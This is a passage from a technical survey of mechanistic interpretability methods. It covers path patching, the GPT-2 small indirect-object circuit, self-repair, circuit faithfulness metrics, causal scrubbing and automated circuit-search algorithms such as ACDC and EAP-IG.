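Ordinary patching affects everything downstream of the patched part. If changing head A alters both head B and the output, A may be acting through B, or it may act directly while B merely amplifies the signal. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, can distinguish these cases. To test the edge from A to B, they did the following:

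1. They ran the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and saved all activations.
2. They ran the clean prompt again with A's output from the corrupted prompt. They froze every other head at its clean output, but let the MLP blocks recompute.
3. They recorded the input that B would have received in this run.
4. They ran the clean prompt a last time, replaced only that input to B, and let everything after B recompute.

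Any change in the final logit difference must have come through the path from A to B. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the method measures A's direct effect on the logits. An attention head has separate query, key and value inputs, so the researcher can test each one on its own. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later turned the technique into a general formalism for claims about where in a model a behaviour arises.

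### The indirect-object circuit

The Mary and John circuit is the standard example of this work done by hand. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than for the wrong one, and it was higher 99.3% of the time (a looser test than ranking the right name above every other token). Each prompt had a corrupted version with the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave an apple to". No name is repeated, so nothing marks one of them as the right answer. Wang and colleagues patched in activations from these corrupted prompts, and also averaged activations over them for mean ablation.

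A person could solve the task by listing the names, discarding any that appears twice, and answering with the one that remains. In Wang and colleagues' account, the heads do much the same. The table gives each head's layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that the previous word was "John" |
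| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went", and so also locate the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry this information to the last word and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the last word to "Mary" and raise its logit |
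| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" too, but lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits. Patching three heads, the name movers, caused a large drop in the logit difference, and patching two others caused a large rise. The name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

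The next step was to find out why the name movers choose "Mary" over "John". Patching the paths into their queries identified the four S-inhibition heads, and after this patch the name movers attended more to the first "John". Wang and colleagues then replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts, in which they had changed the names, their positions or both. The resulting logit difference was roughly

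2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each term is 1 if that information is correct and −1 if it is reversed. The heads therefore communicate mainly where the repeated name first appeared, and only secondarily which name it is.

Patching the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values revealed two duplicate token heads and two induction heads. Patching the induction heads' keys then revealed the previous token heads. The induction heads were a surprise because here they help locate a word instead of predicting the word that follows it.

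When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. How to interpret that score depends on questions of faithfulness discussed later. They left all the MLP blocks in place. Removing any single block other than the first did little harm, but removing all the blocks after the first left the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore shows which heads are responsible when the MLP blocks are intact.

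### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, much less than we would expect if those heads produced the answer. They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads were now promoting "Mary". Among the heads with no other role, they called the eight strongest "backup name movers". The negative name movers also suppressed "Mary" less, and one began to promote it.

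McGrath and colleagues found the same phenomenon, now called self-repair, in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. This recovery came from later attention layers, which contributed more, and from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer but now lowered it less.

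Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text, as

self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect of the head)

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of several model families. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution.

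Nobody has fully explained why a network compensates for damage that never occurs in use. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training and so favours networks with backup components. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

Some self-repair happens because the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length before computing the logits. A head that helps the right answer often writes in the same direction as other parts, so removing it shortens the stream, and dividing by the smaller number makes the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this accounts for up to 30% of self-repair.

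Another cause is that a later part may have been cancelling some of the head's output all along. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit drops by only 0.3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this cancelling already happens in the undamaged model, and reports that all seven heads that follow its proposed law on the Mary and John task are counterweights of this kind. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one wrote. When they weakened the earlier layer's contribution, the next layer corrected it less. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup name movers.

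Cancellation probably doesn't explain all of the repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of repair. Heads and MLP blocks outside a known set of suppressing heads contributed 0.51 logits of that, although an MLP block that merely subtracted less would also count towards this figure. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that each does it only if no earlier head has. As evidence, they found that the backup heads start moving names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to have such substitutes.

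### Which part is then responsible?

Self-repair can make a part's direct effect differ from the effect of removing it, though one would expect the two to agree. The name movers have the largest direct effects on the answer, but removing them hardly changes it. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility belongs to the part that has the effect in the intact network or to the parts that compensate after an ablation. The direct effect measures what a head contributes in normal operation, while the ablation tests whether the model can produce the behaviour without it. A claim of responsibility is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which other parts were working.

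This matters most for finding the backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads by how much damage ablating each one alone caused. The chance that a backup head ranked above an ordinary one was 0.60, barely better than a coin toss. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed raised that chance to 0.94.

Self-repair is less of a problem than it sounds for deciding which heads belong in a circuit. If later parts restore 70% of a large effect, the remaining 30% is usually still visible. Rushing and Nanda note that a few parts matter far more than the rest, so even greatly underestimating a part's effect seldom hides an important one. Borderline parts are more likely to be misjudged, because the amount of repair varies so much.

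Researchers also reuse measurements, assuming that a head that adds 0.5 to the logit difference will still add 0.5 after another head changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one part at a time generally can't test this. Patching an early head lets the later one recompute, and patching the later head leaves the early one at its clean value, so neither experiment sets both independently. Kadu and colleagues set both for the edge from S-inhibition heads to name movers. Changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, and a replication on 24 new prompts agreed. The assumption therefore seems safe for this edge, although they call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

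### States the model never meets

A more general objection is that ablation can produce combinations of activations that no text would cause. The model never encountered them in training, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. In synthetic examples, this switched on a hidden pathway that the network did not normally use, and which produced exactly the output the researcher's hypothesis predicted. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that other departures are harmless because later parts of the network do not respond to them, but that in a real network there is no ground truth for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

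Resample ablation partly solves this problem, since it uses only values that the part takes on real inputs, but those values may not fit with what the rest of the model is processing. If a name mover's output comes from a sentence about Bob, it promotes "Bob" while the rest of the model is processing Mary and John. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the harm from such false information "spoofing". They distinguish it from "deletion", the loss of the true information, which is all that a part's importance should depend on.

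Their solution is to replace the activation with whichever constant does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M with the part set to a, M)]

Here M is the full model, L measures how far the altered model's predictions are from M's, and E is the average over the task's inputs. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than a*. Drawing values at random averages the damage from different constants, and an average is never lower than the minimum. Since a* removes all the information the part carried about the input, Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that done by a* to spoofing.

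By this measure, spoofing accounted for most of the damage in earlier results. For the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Resampling was supposed to keep the model close to normal, but it came out worse than mean ablation.

Optimal ablation does not fully answer the objection, because a* need not be a value that the model ever produces. Li and Janson also accept that some spoofing may remain, since every possible value might convey some information. Because they choose a* using the task's own prompts, it can preserve information that all those prompts share. If a head only signalled that some name appears twice, a* could supply the same signal and make the head look unimportant. Wang and colleagues had averaged over prompts with three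 different names to remove that kind of information.

Changing the text instead of the activations avoids unnatural states. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding repeated names, then repeating the correct name, "Mary", should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", in the middle of the prompt, so that both names appeared twice. The model then ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, but showing which heads detect it requires interventions on the activations.

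## When a circuit is a faithful account of the model

The experiments described so far test one part or one edge at a time. Researchers who publish a whole circuit make the larger claim that its parts together produce the behaviour and that the rest of the model adds little. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging such a claim, and later work has mostly kept these criteria but measured them differently.

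### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when researchers keep circuit C and ablate everything else, and F(M) the average for the full model.

- **Faithfulness** means that the circuit alone behaves like the full model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness** means that the circuit includes every part the model uses for the behaviour. If researchers remove any set K of the circuit's parts from both the circuit and the model, the two should still behave alike, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K.
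- **Minimality** means that the circuit has no useless parts. For every part v there is some set K of other parts such that, once K is gone, removing v as well makes a large difference.

Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and either can produce the answer. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful but not complete, because removing all of C₁ leaves nothing of the circuit, while the model still answers correctly using C₂. The two circuits together are complete. They are also minimal, because each part of C₁ becomes essential once C₂ is removed, even though removing that part changes nothing while C₂ is intact. If the definition of minimality did not allow a set K to be removed first, backup heads would always appear unnecessary.

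The Mary and John circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, giving it a score of 87%. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference. Completeness is harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Removing random subsets, or whole classes of heads, affected the circuit and the model similarly. But the circuit is not complete, because a greedy search, which chose heads one by one to make the two disagree, found sets whose removal made their logit differences differ by as much as 3.09.

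Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the larger circuit did, so faithfulness alone would have favoured it. But it was the worse account of the model, and even random removals showed that it was incomplete.

Minimality also comes in several strengths, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains. Testing a circuit by removing one part at a time can make it look minimal when it isn't. For example, two parts may cancel each other out, so that removing either one alone makes the circuit unfaithful but removing both does not. The strongest version of minimality requires that no smaller circuit is faithful.

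### The normalised score

Dividing F(C) by F(M) has a flaw, since a model may still slightly favour the right answer when researchers ablate everything. Arora and colleagues use a formula from Marks and colleagues that subtracts this baseline:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the measure of the behaviour, usually the logit difference, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. If the full model scores 4.0, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, then faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80. Dividing 3.3 by 4.0 would give 0.83, but that would include the 0.5 that the model scores without the circuit.

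The score can go above 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a circuit of 189 heads that does better than the whole model. The score can also be negative, which means the circuit does worse than the empty circuit. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for a three-person version of the Mary and John task that scored −0.85 on its own prompts.

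Arora and colleagues measure completeness with the same formula, but replace C with everything outside the circuit. If the model in our example scores 1.2 without the circuit, the result is (1.2 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.20, where 0 is ideal. This is much weaker than the original criterion because it tests only the removal of the entire circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports an equivalent number called "kill", which is 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as removing everything. The paper treats kill as separate from faithfulness because other parts of the model can compensate for a missing circuit.

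A further complication is that researchers use faithfulness for two purposes. Some want the parts that help the model get the answer right, and others want everything that affects the answer, including parts that do harm. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore split the score in two. They measure the faithfulness f of circuits of many sizes, where k is the share of the model's edges in the circuit, and calculate

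CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. A circuit with f = 1.3 improves CPR, where higher is better, but adds an error of 0.3 to CMD, where 0 is best. Using many sizes also rewards methods that find small circuits. Not everyone accepts CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that it penalises methods for successfully finding harmful parts, since including those parts lowers f.

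### What an average can hide

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit has 7 on one and 1 on the other. The circuit's average is also 4, which gives it a perfect score, but it is off by 3 on both prompts.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the Mary and John circuit's faithfulness score varied widely from prompt to prompt, reaching tens of thousands of percent on a few. The score's denominator is the full model's logit difference between the two names, so the score can become this extreme when the model barely prefers one name.

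uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases directly. They measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions, which is 0 when the two give every token the same probability and grows as they differ. Over a million pairs of a prompt and a replacement prompt, the Mary and John circuit had a mean divergence of 5.15 and a maximum of 14.64. In the worst case, Sean and Tiffany go to the house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The model's top answer was "Tiffany", and the circuit's was "them". Many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, so parts outside the circuit may matter more in romantic contexts.

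The test itself probably causes some of these failures. The ablated parts received activations from unrelated sentences, and one sentence about Samuel, Adam and Daniel appears in five of the ten worst pairs. This looks like the "spoofing" that Li and Janson describe, where a replacement activation adds false information. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used replacement sentences with the same place and object, the mean divergence fell to 0.59. But the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, so the circuit does fail on some ordinary prompts.

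Not every circuit fails this way. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and researchers have identified a circuit for this "greater-than" task. Even in the circuit's ten worst cases, its top answer matched the model's.

### How the choice of test changes the score

Miller and colleagues also showed how much a score depends on the details of the ablation. They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same method. They then retested the Mary and John circuit, changing one detail at a time:

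| Change to the original test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Ignore which token positions belong to the circuit | Lower |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |
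| Average activations over more replacement prompts | Higher |

The score was also higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. Miller and colleagues concluded that Wang and colleagues might have found a different circuit if they had chosen a different test.

The choice of ablation partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a model built using Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. The model calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing that edge's activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, so the edge seems irrelevant, but setting it to zero removes the position and breaks the model, so the edge seems essential. Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on whether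 we count working out the position as part of the task. Similarly, zero ablation of GPT-2 tests for the parts that determine that the next word should be a name, while mean ablation leaves that information in place.

Later work has made scores easier to compare but has not removed this dependence. MIB fixes the replacement prompts and the formulas, and the organisers of a 2025 competition adopted its two metrics (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). Other researchers still use their own methods. *MechRL* (2026) calculates faithfulness from KL divergence instead of the logit difference. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the scores of individual prompts, which Miller and colleagues had found raises the result, and accepts the smallest circuit that reaches 85%.

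A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether the test is run on nodes or edges. Researchers often specify a circuit as a list of edges, but test it by keeping every outgoing edge of each node that has at least one edge on the list, so the test keeps many edges that aren't in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless researchers state what they ablated and what they replaced it with.

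### Causal scrubbing

Even a perfect faithfulness score shows only that the parts of a circuit can produce the behaviour. It does not test the researcher's account of what each part does. The Mary and John circuit would still score 87% if that account were wrong about its "duplicate token" heads.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a way to test a researcher's account of which parts of a model matter and what information each one carries. If the account is right, replacing a part's activation with its activation on any other input where it would carry the same information should not hurt the model's performance.

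For example, suppose a model receives three numbers, and a researcher believes that part A detects whether the first exceeds 3, part B detects whether the second does, and part D combines them to report whether either does. A further part, C, and the third number supposedly don't matter. The test works backwards from the output:

1. Pick an input at random, such as (5, 6, 7). Here D should report "yes".
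2. Pick another input for which D should also report "yes", such as (8, 0, 4), and use it to calculate D.
3. D needs a value from A. Take it from a third input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about the first number, such as (9, 1, 2).
4. D also needs a value from B. Take it from a fourth input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about the second number, such as (2, 3, 6).
5. Take C's activation, and any numbers that supposedly don't matter to A or B, from inputs chosen at random.
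6. Calculate the output and check it against the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

Repeating this many times shows how much of its performance the model keeps. Causal scrubbing is stricter than ordinary ablation because it also changes the activations inside the circuit and makes all the permitted swaps at once. A mistake about what A represents would therefore lower performance, whereas ordinary ablation leaves A unchanged.

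Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. It made three claims about the model. Testing two claims together preserved 88% or 84% of the performance, depending on the pair, and testing all three preserved 72%. In a two-layer model, the standard account of how an induction head works preserved only 35%. The score rose to 86% after the team revised the account to let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one and to allow for some other pathways. The standard account is therefore only a rough description, even in a very small model.

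Causal scrubbing can still accept a wrong account. If two properties always occur together in the data, it cannot show which one a part of the model detects. It can also overrate an account that omits parts that suppress the right answer, because scrambling those parts may improve performance.

It is also unclear how to interpret an intermediate score such as 72%. In a comment on the post some months later, a member of the team wrote that they were "pretty confused about this" and proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding inputs that fool the model. Buck Shlegeris, a developer of the method who may have written that comment too, later wrote that the low scores had led the team to give up interpretability research. He also doubted that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of anything larger than a toy model. Another commenter replied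 that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up well under the method.

### Models with known circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so when a proposed circuit scores low, it is hard to tell whether the circuit or the test is wrong. Researchers therefore also build models whose circuits they know in advance.

Tracr models are the simplest case because the program they are compiled from determines the circuit. In an earlier study, three search algorithms had failed to fully recover the circuits of two Tracr models. Miller and colleagues found that the circuits treated as correct were defined under zero ablation, while the algorithms replaced activations with ones from other inputs. When they used the same ablation method for both and made all three algorithms score edges, each algorithm recovered both circuits perfectly.

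But Tracr models are nothing like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and none of their features are in superposition, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out. They instead trained 86 small transformers to contain a given circuit. Most of the circuits came from Tracr programs, and one was a simplified version of the Mary and John circuit. Training rewarded each model for three things:

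- It had to give the right output.
- When the researchers swapped the activation of a part assigned to a step of the circuit, the output had to change just as the circuit predicts.
- When they swapped the activation of any other part, the output had to stay the same.

An earlier training method lacked the last requirement, and its models still used parts outside the intended circuit. The new models' weights look much more like those of ordinary networks. On 16 of the new models, the best search methods were ACDC, which tests edges by ablating them in turn, and EAP-IG, which estimates their effects from gradients. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

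Success on InterpBench may not carry over to ordinary models, because each of its models is tiny and does only one task. Gupta and colleagues warn that results may differ in larger networks, and Mueller and colleagues provide some evidence that they do. They trained a model with a known circuit for the Mary and John task and measured how well each search method ranked the true edges above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The best method, a version of EAP-IG, scored 0.81. Measuring each edge's exact effect scored 0.28, lower than the 0.44 for random rankings. But in GPT-2 small, the exact method found the most faithful circuits for the same task, with a CMD of 0.02 compared with 0.75 for random circuits.

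The comparison is imperfect because the two models differ and the exact method is so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. Still, a method that scores well on faithfulness in one model can be bad at finding the true circuit in another. Nobody can check directly whether the method found the true circuit in GPT-2.

### Hypothesis tests and random circuits

A score of 0.80 is also hard to judge without knowing what chance would produce. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the three criteria into statistical tests:

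- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should outperform the full model about half the time (between 40% and 60%).
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that the researchers added at random.

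Shi and colleagues tested six circuits for equivalence, independence and minimality. The two circuits from Tracr passed all three tests. An induction circuit in a small transformer passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions passed only minimality. The Mary and John circuit and the greater-than circuit failed all three. About 20% of the edges in the Mary and John circuit and 50% of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. A pass on equivalence or independence means only that the test detected no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests miss one.

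Because these standards are demanding, the circuits were also compared with random ones. The Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are clearly not arbitrary, even though they are neither complete nor minimal.

Random comparisons also showed that the damage from removing a circuit can be misleading. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, removing either of these two circuits did more harm than removing the entire model. The effect disappeared when they used zero ablation instead, so it probably came from the choice of replacement prompts.

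More recent work still uses this kind of baseline. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, a circuit of 79 heads keeps about 60% of the model's margin for the right answer. A random set of about as many heads from the same layers does about as badly as keeping no heads. An untrained network with random weights can also serve as a baseline. If a search method found equally faithful circuits there, a high faithfulness score would be weak evidence of what the trained model had learned.

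### Beyond the data used for discovery

Each of these scores applies to a particular set of prompts, and a simplified account of a model can match the model on those prompts but fail on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed this with transformers trained on controlled tasks, including balanced brackets and code completion. They simplified the models' activations by reducing the number of dimensions or grouping similar activations, then compared the simplified models with the originals on inputs similar to the training data and on inputs that differed from it systematically.

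The simplified versions matched the original models better on familiar inputs than on new ones. On the new inputs, some failed where the original succeeded, and others succeeded where it failed. The second kind of error would lead a researcher to expect the model to handle cases it gets wrong, and it is easy to overlook because a simplified version that gets more answers right looks like a better explanation.

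Friedman and colleagues did not test circuits, so their result shows only that circuits could have the same problem. More direct evidence comes from the experiment by Rai and colleagues described earlier, in which rewording a task often made its circuit fail. A researcher who wants to predict what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs therefore has to test the circuit on such inputs too.

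## Algorithms that search for circuits

Wang and colleagues found the Mary and John circuit by hand, working back from the output one patching experiment at a time. This is slow even in GPT-2 small, and few behaviours have received as much attention. Researchers have therefore written algorithms that select which edges belong in a circuit. The algorithms return only a list of edges, so people still have to work out what each one does.

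### The search problem

The researcher supplies a model, a set of clean prompts, and a corrupted version of each prompt. To run the model with only the edges of a circuit C, each part v receives

input to v = Σ [ i · z + (1 − i) · z̃ ]

The sum runs over all edges that lead to v from an earlier part u. The switch i is 1 if the edge is in C and 0 if it is not, z is u's output in the current run, and z̃ is u's output on the corrupted prompt. The result is the full model run on the clean prompt if every switch is 1, and on the corrupted prompt if every switch is 0.

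Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, state the task as an optimisation problem:

minimise E[ D(full model's predictions, C's predictions) ] over all circuits C with at most k edges

Here E is the average over the prompts and D is usually the KL divergence. One can also fix the faithfulness and look for the smallest C. Most algorithms have a setting that trades size against faithfulness, and researchers run them at several values of that setting.

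*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. This count is higher than the 9,504 pairs of heads mentioned earlier because it treats each head's query, key and value inputs separately and includes the MLP blocks, the embedding and the final output. Each edge can be in or out of the circuit, so there are 2^32,491 possible circuits, a number with 9,781 digits. Nobody can try them all, and a later section covers proofs that the problem is hard in general. The algorithms below therefore look for a good circuit but don't guarantee the best one.

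### Removing edges one at a time

The most direct approach is to remove edges in turn and keep the ones whose loss does damage. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, called their version ACDC, for Automatic Circuit Discovery. It works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold τ and start with every edge in the circuit.
2. Go through the parts in order, from the output back to the input. Skip any part that has lost all its outgoing edges, since it can no longer affect the output.
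3. For each edge into the current part, switch the edge to its corrupted value and run the model on the prompts.
4. If the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

A higher τ gives a smaller and usually less faithful circuit. Testing each edge takes one forward pass (a run of the model on the prompts), so the compute required grows with the number of edges.

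On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and ACDC's circuit included all five types of component they had described. On the Mary and John task, ACDC returned only heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit.

However, ACDC missed some of the heads. The negative name movers lower the logit of the right answer, so removing them raises the logit difference. A search for a circuit that keeps the logit difference high will therefore discard them. Even with KL divergence, which should prevent this because it penalises any change in the predictions, ACDC recovered the negative heads only at very low thresholds.

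Conmy and colleagues also treated several hand-found circuits as the right answer and scored how well ACDC separated the edges in those circuits from the model's other edges, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With KL divergence as the measure, ACDC scored 0.87 on the Mary and John task and 0.85 on greater-than. With each task's own measure, the scores fell to 0.59 and 0.46, so the choice of measure made a large difference. The scores are only a rough guide to accuracy because the hand-found circuits are imperfect too.

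The order in which ACDC tests parts of the model can also change the circuit it finds. In the earlier example of max(a, b), either part can produce the output alone. If ACDC tests a first, it removes a because the output doesn't change without it. The output then depends entirely on b, so ACDC keeps b. If it tests b first, it keeps a instead. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but each leaves out half of the mechanism.

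### Estimating every effect from gradients

ACDC is slow because it measures each edge in a separate run. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects together. If L is the measure of the behaviour, the estimated effect of corrupting the edge from u to v is

(z̃ − z) · (gradient of L with respect to v's input)

This is how far the activation would move, multiplied by how steeply L changes at the starting point. One forward pass on each prompt gives z and z̃ for every part, and one backward pass (the calculation that computes gradients during training) gives the gradient for every input. These three passes are enough to score all 32,491 edges.

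In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the estimate to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). It keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, using a tiny fraction of the compute.

This was surprising because the estimates were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects. Syed and colleagues recommended running EAP first to discard most of the edges, then ACDC on what remained.

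#### Where the gradient fails

A gradient describes only what happens close to the starting point. Suppose a part's output is min(a, 1), with a = 3 on the clean prompt and a = 0 on the corrupted one. The true effect of corrupting a is

min(0, 1) − min(3, 1) = 0 − 1 = −1

The function is flat above 1, so its gradient at a = 3 is zero, and the estimate is

(0 − 3) × 0 = 0

EAP would rank this edge last, even though the output depends on it.

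Hanna and colleagues fixed this by borrowing integrated gradients, a technique for finding which parts of an input matter to a model. Instead of taking the gradient at the clean value, one averages it along the straight path between the corrupted and clean values. In the example, the gradient is 1 while a is between 0 and 1, and 0 while a is between 1 and 3. The average is 1/3, and the estimate becomes

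(0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1

which is exactly right. In practice, the method, called EAP-IG, takes the gradient at a few evenly spaced points. Hanna and colleagues used five, which here would be 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only 0.6 lies on the slope, so the average gradient is 1/5 and the estimate is −0.6. This is still too small, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant.

In a transformer, EAP-IG blends the embeddings of the two prompts and recomputes all the activations from each blend. Because the activations all change together, its scores may not equal the true effects of patching single edges, no matter how many blends it uses. Another version blends the activations one layer at a time, which takes more computation in models with more layers.

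EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence, unlike EAP. On the clean prompt, the divergence compares the model's predictions with themselves, so it is at its minimum of zero. Its gradient is therefore zero everywhere, and EAP would score every edge zero. EAP-IG mostly takes gradients at blended prompts, where the gradient isn't zero.

#### Faithful circuits and familiar ones

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching of each edge on six tasks in GPT-2 small. For subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP had chosen edges out of heads that had no edges coming in, so those heads received only corrupted input. It had also scored the edge from the embedding to the first MLP block too low, though the model can barely work without it. On a task where the model must name a category, such as "gems" after "diamonds, and other",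 EAP-IG's circuit with 2,000 edges was fully faithful, while EAP's circuit of the same size was about half as faithful. But on the Mary and John task, the faithfulness of both methods' circuits levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while exact patching soon passed 0.8.

The improvement came from EAP-IG's better identification of the few dozen most important edges, which matter most for a small circuit. Its errors were not consistently smaller.

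These results also cast doubt on the earlier practice of judging algorithms by how closely their circuits resemble hand-found ones. Some of EAP's circuits were unfaithful even though they shared many parts with hand-found circuits, because one missing edge can disable everything after it.

### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC keeps or removes each edge in turn, and gradient estimates score each edge separately. A third approach adjusts all the switches together by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. But gradient descent makes small changes, and a switch that can only be 0 or 1 can't be changed by a small amount.

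Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used an existing solution from research on pruning. Each switch gets an adjustable number θ, which controls how likely the switch is to be on. At every training step, the method draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes

S = σ( (log(U / (1 − U)) + θ) / β )

Z = min(1, max(0, 1.2 S − 0.1))

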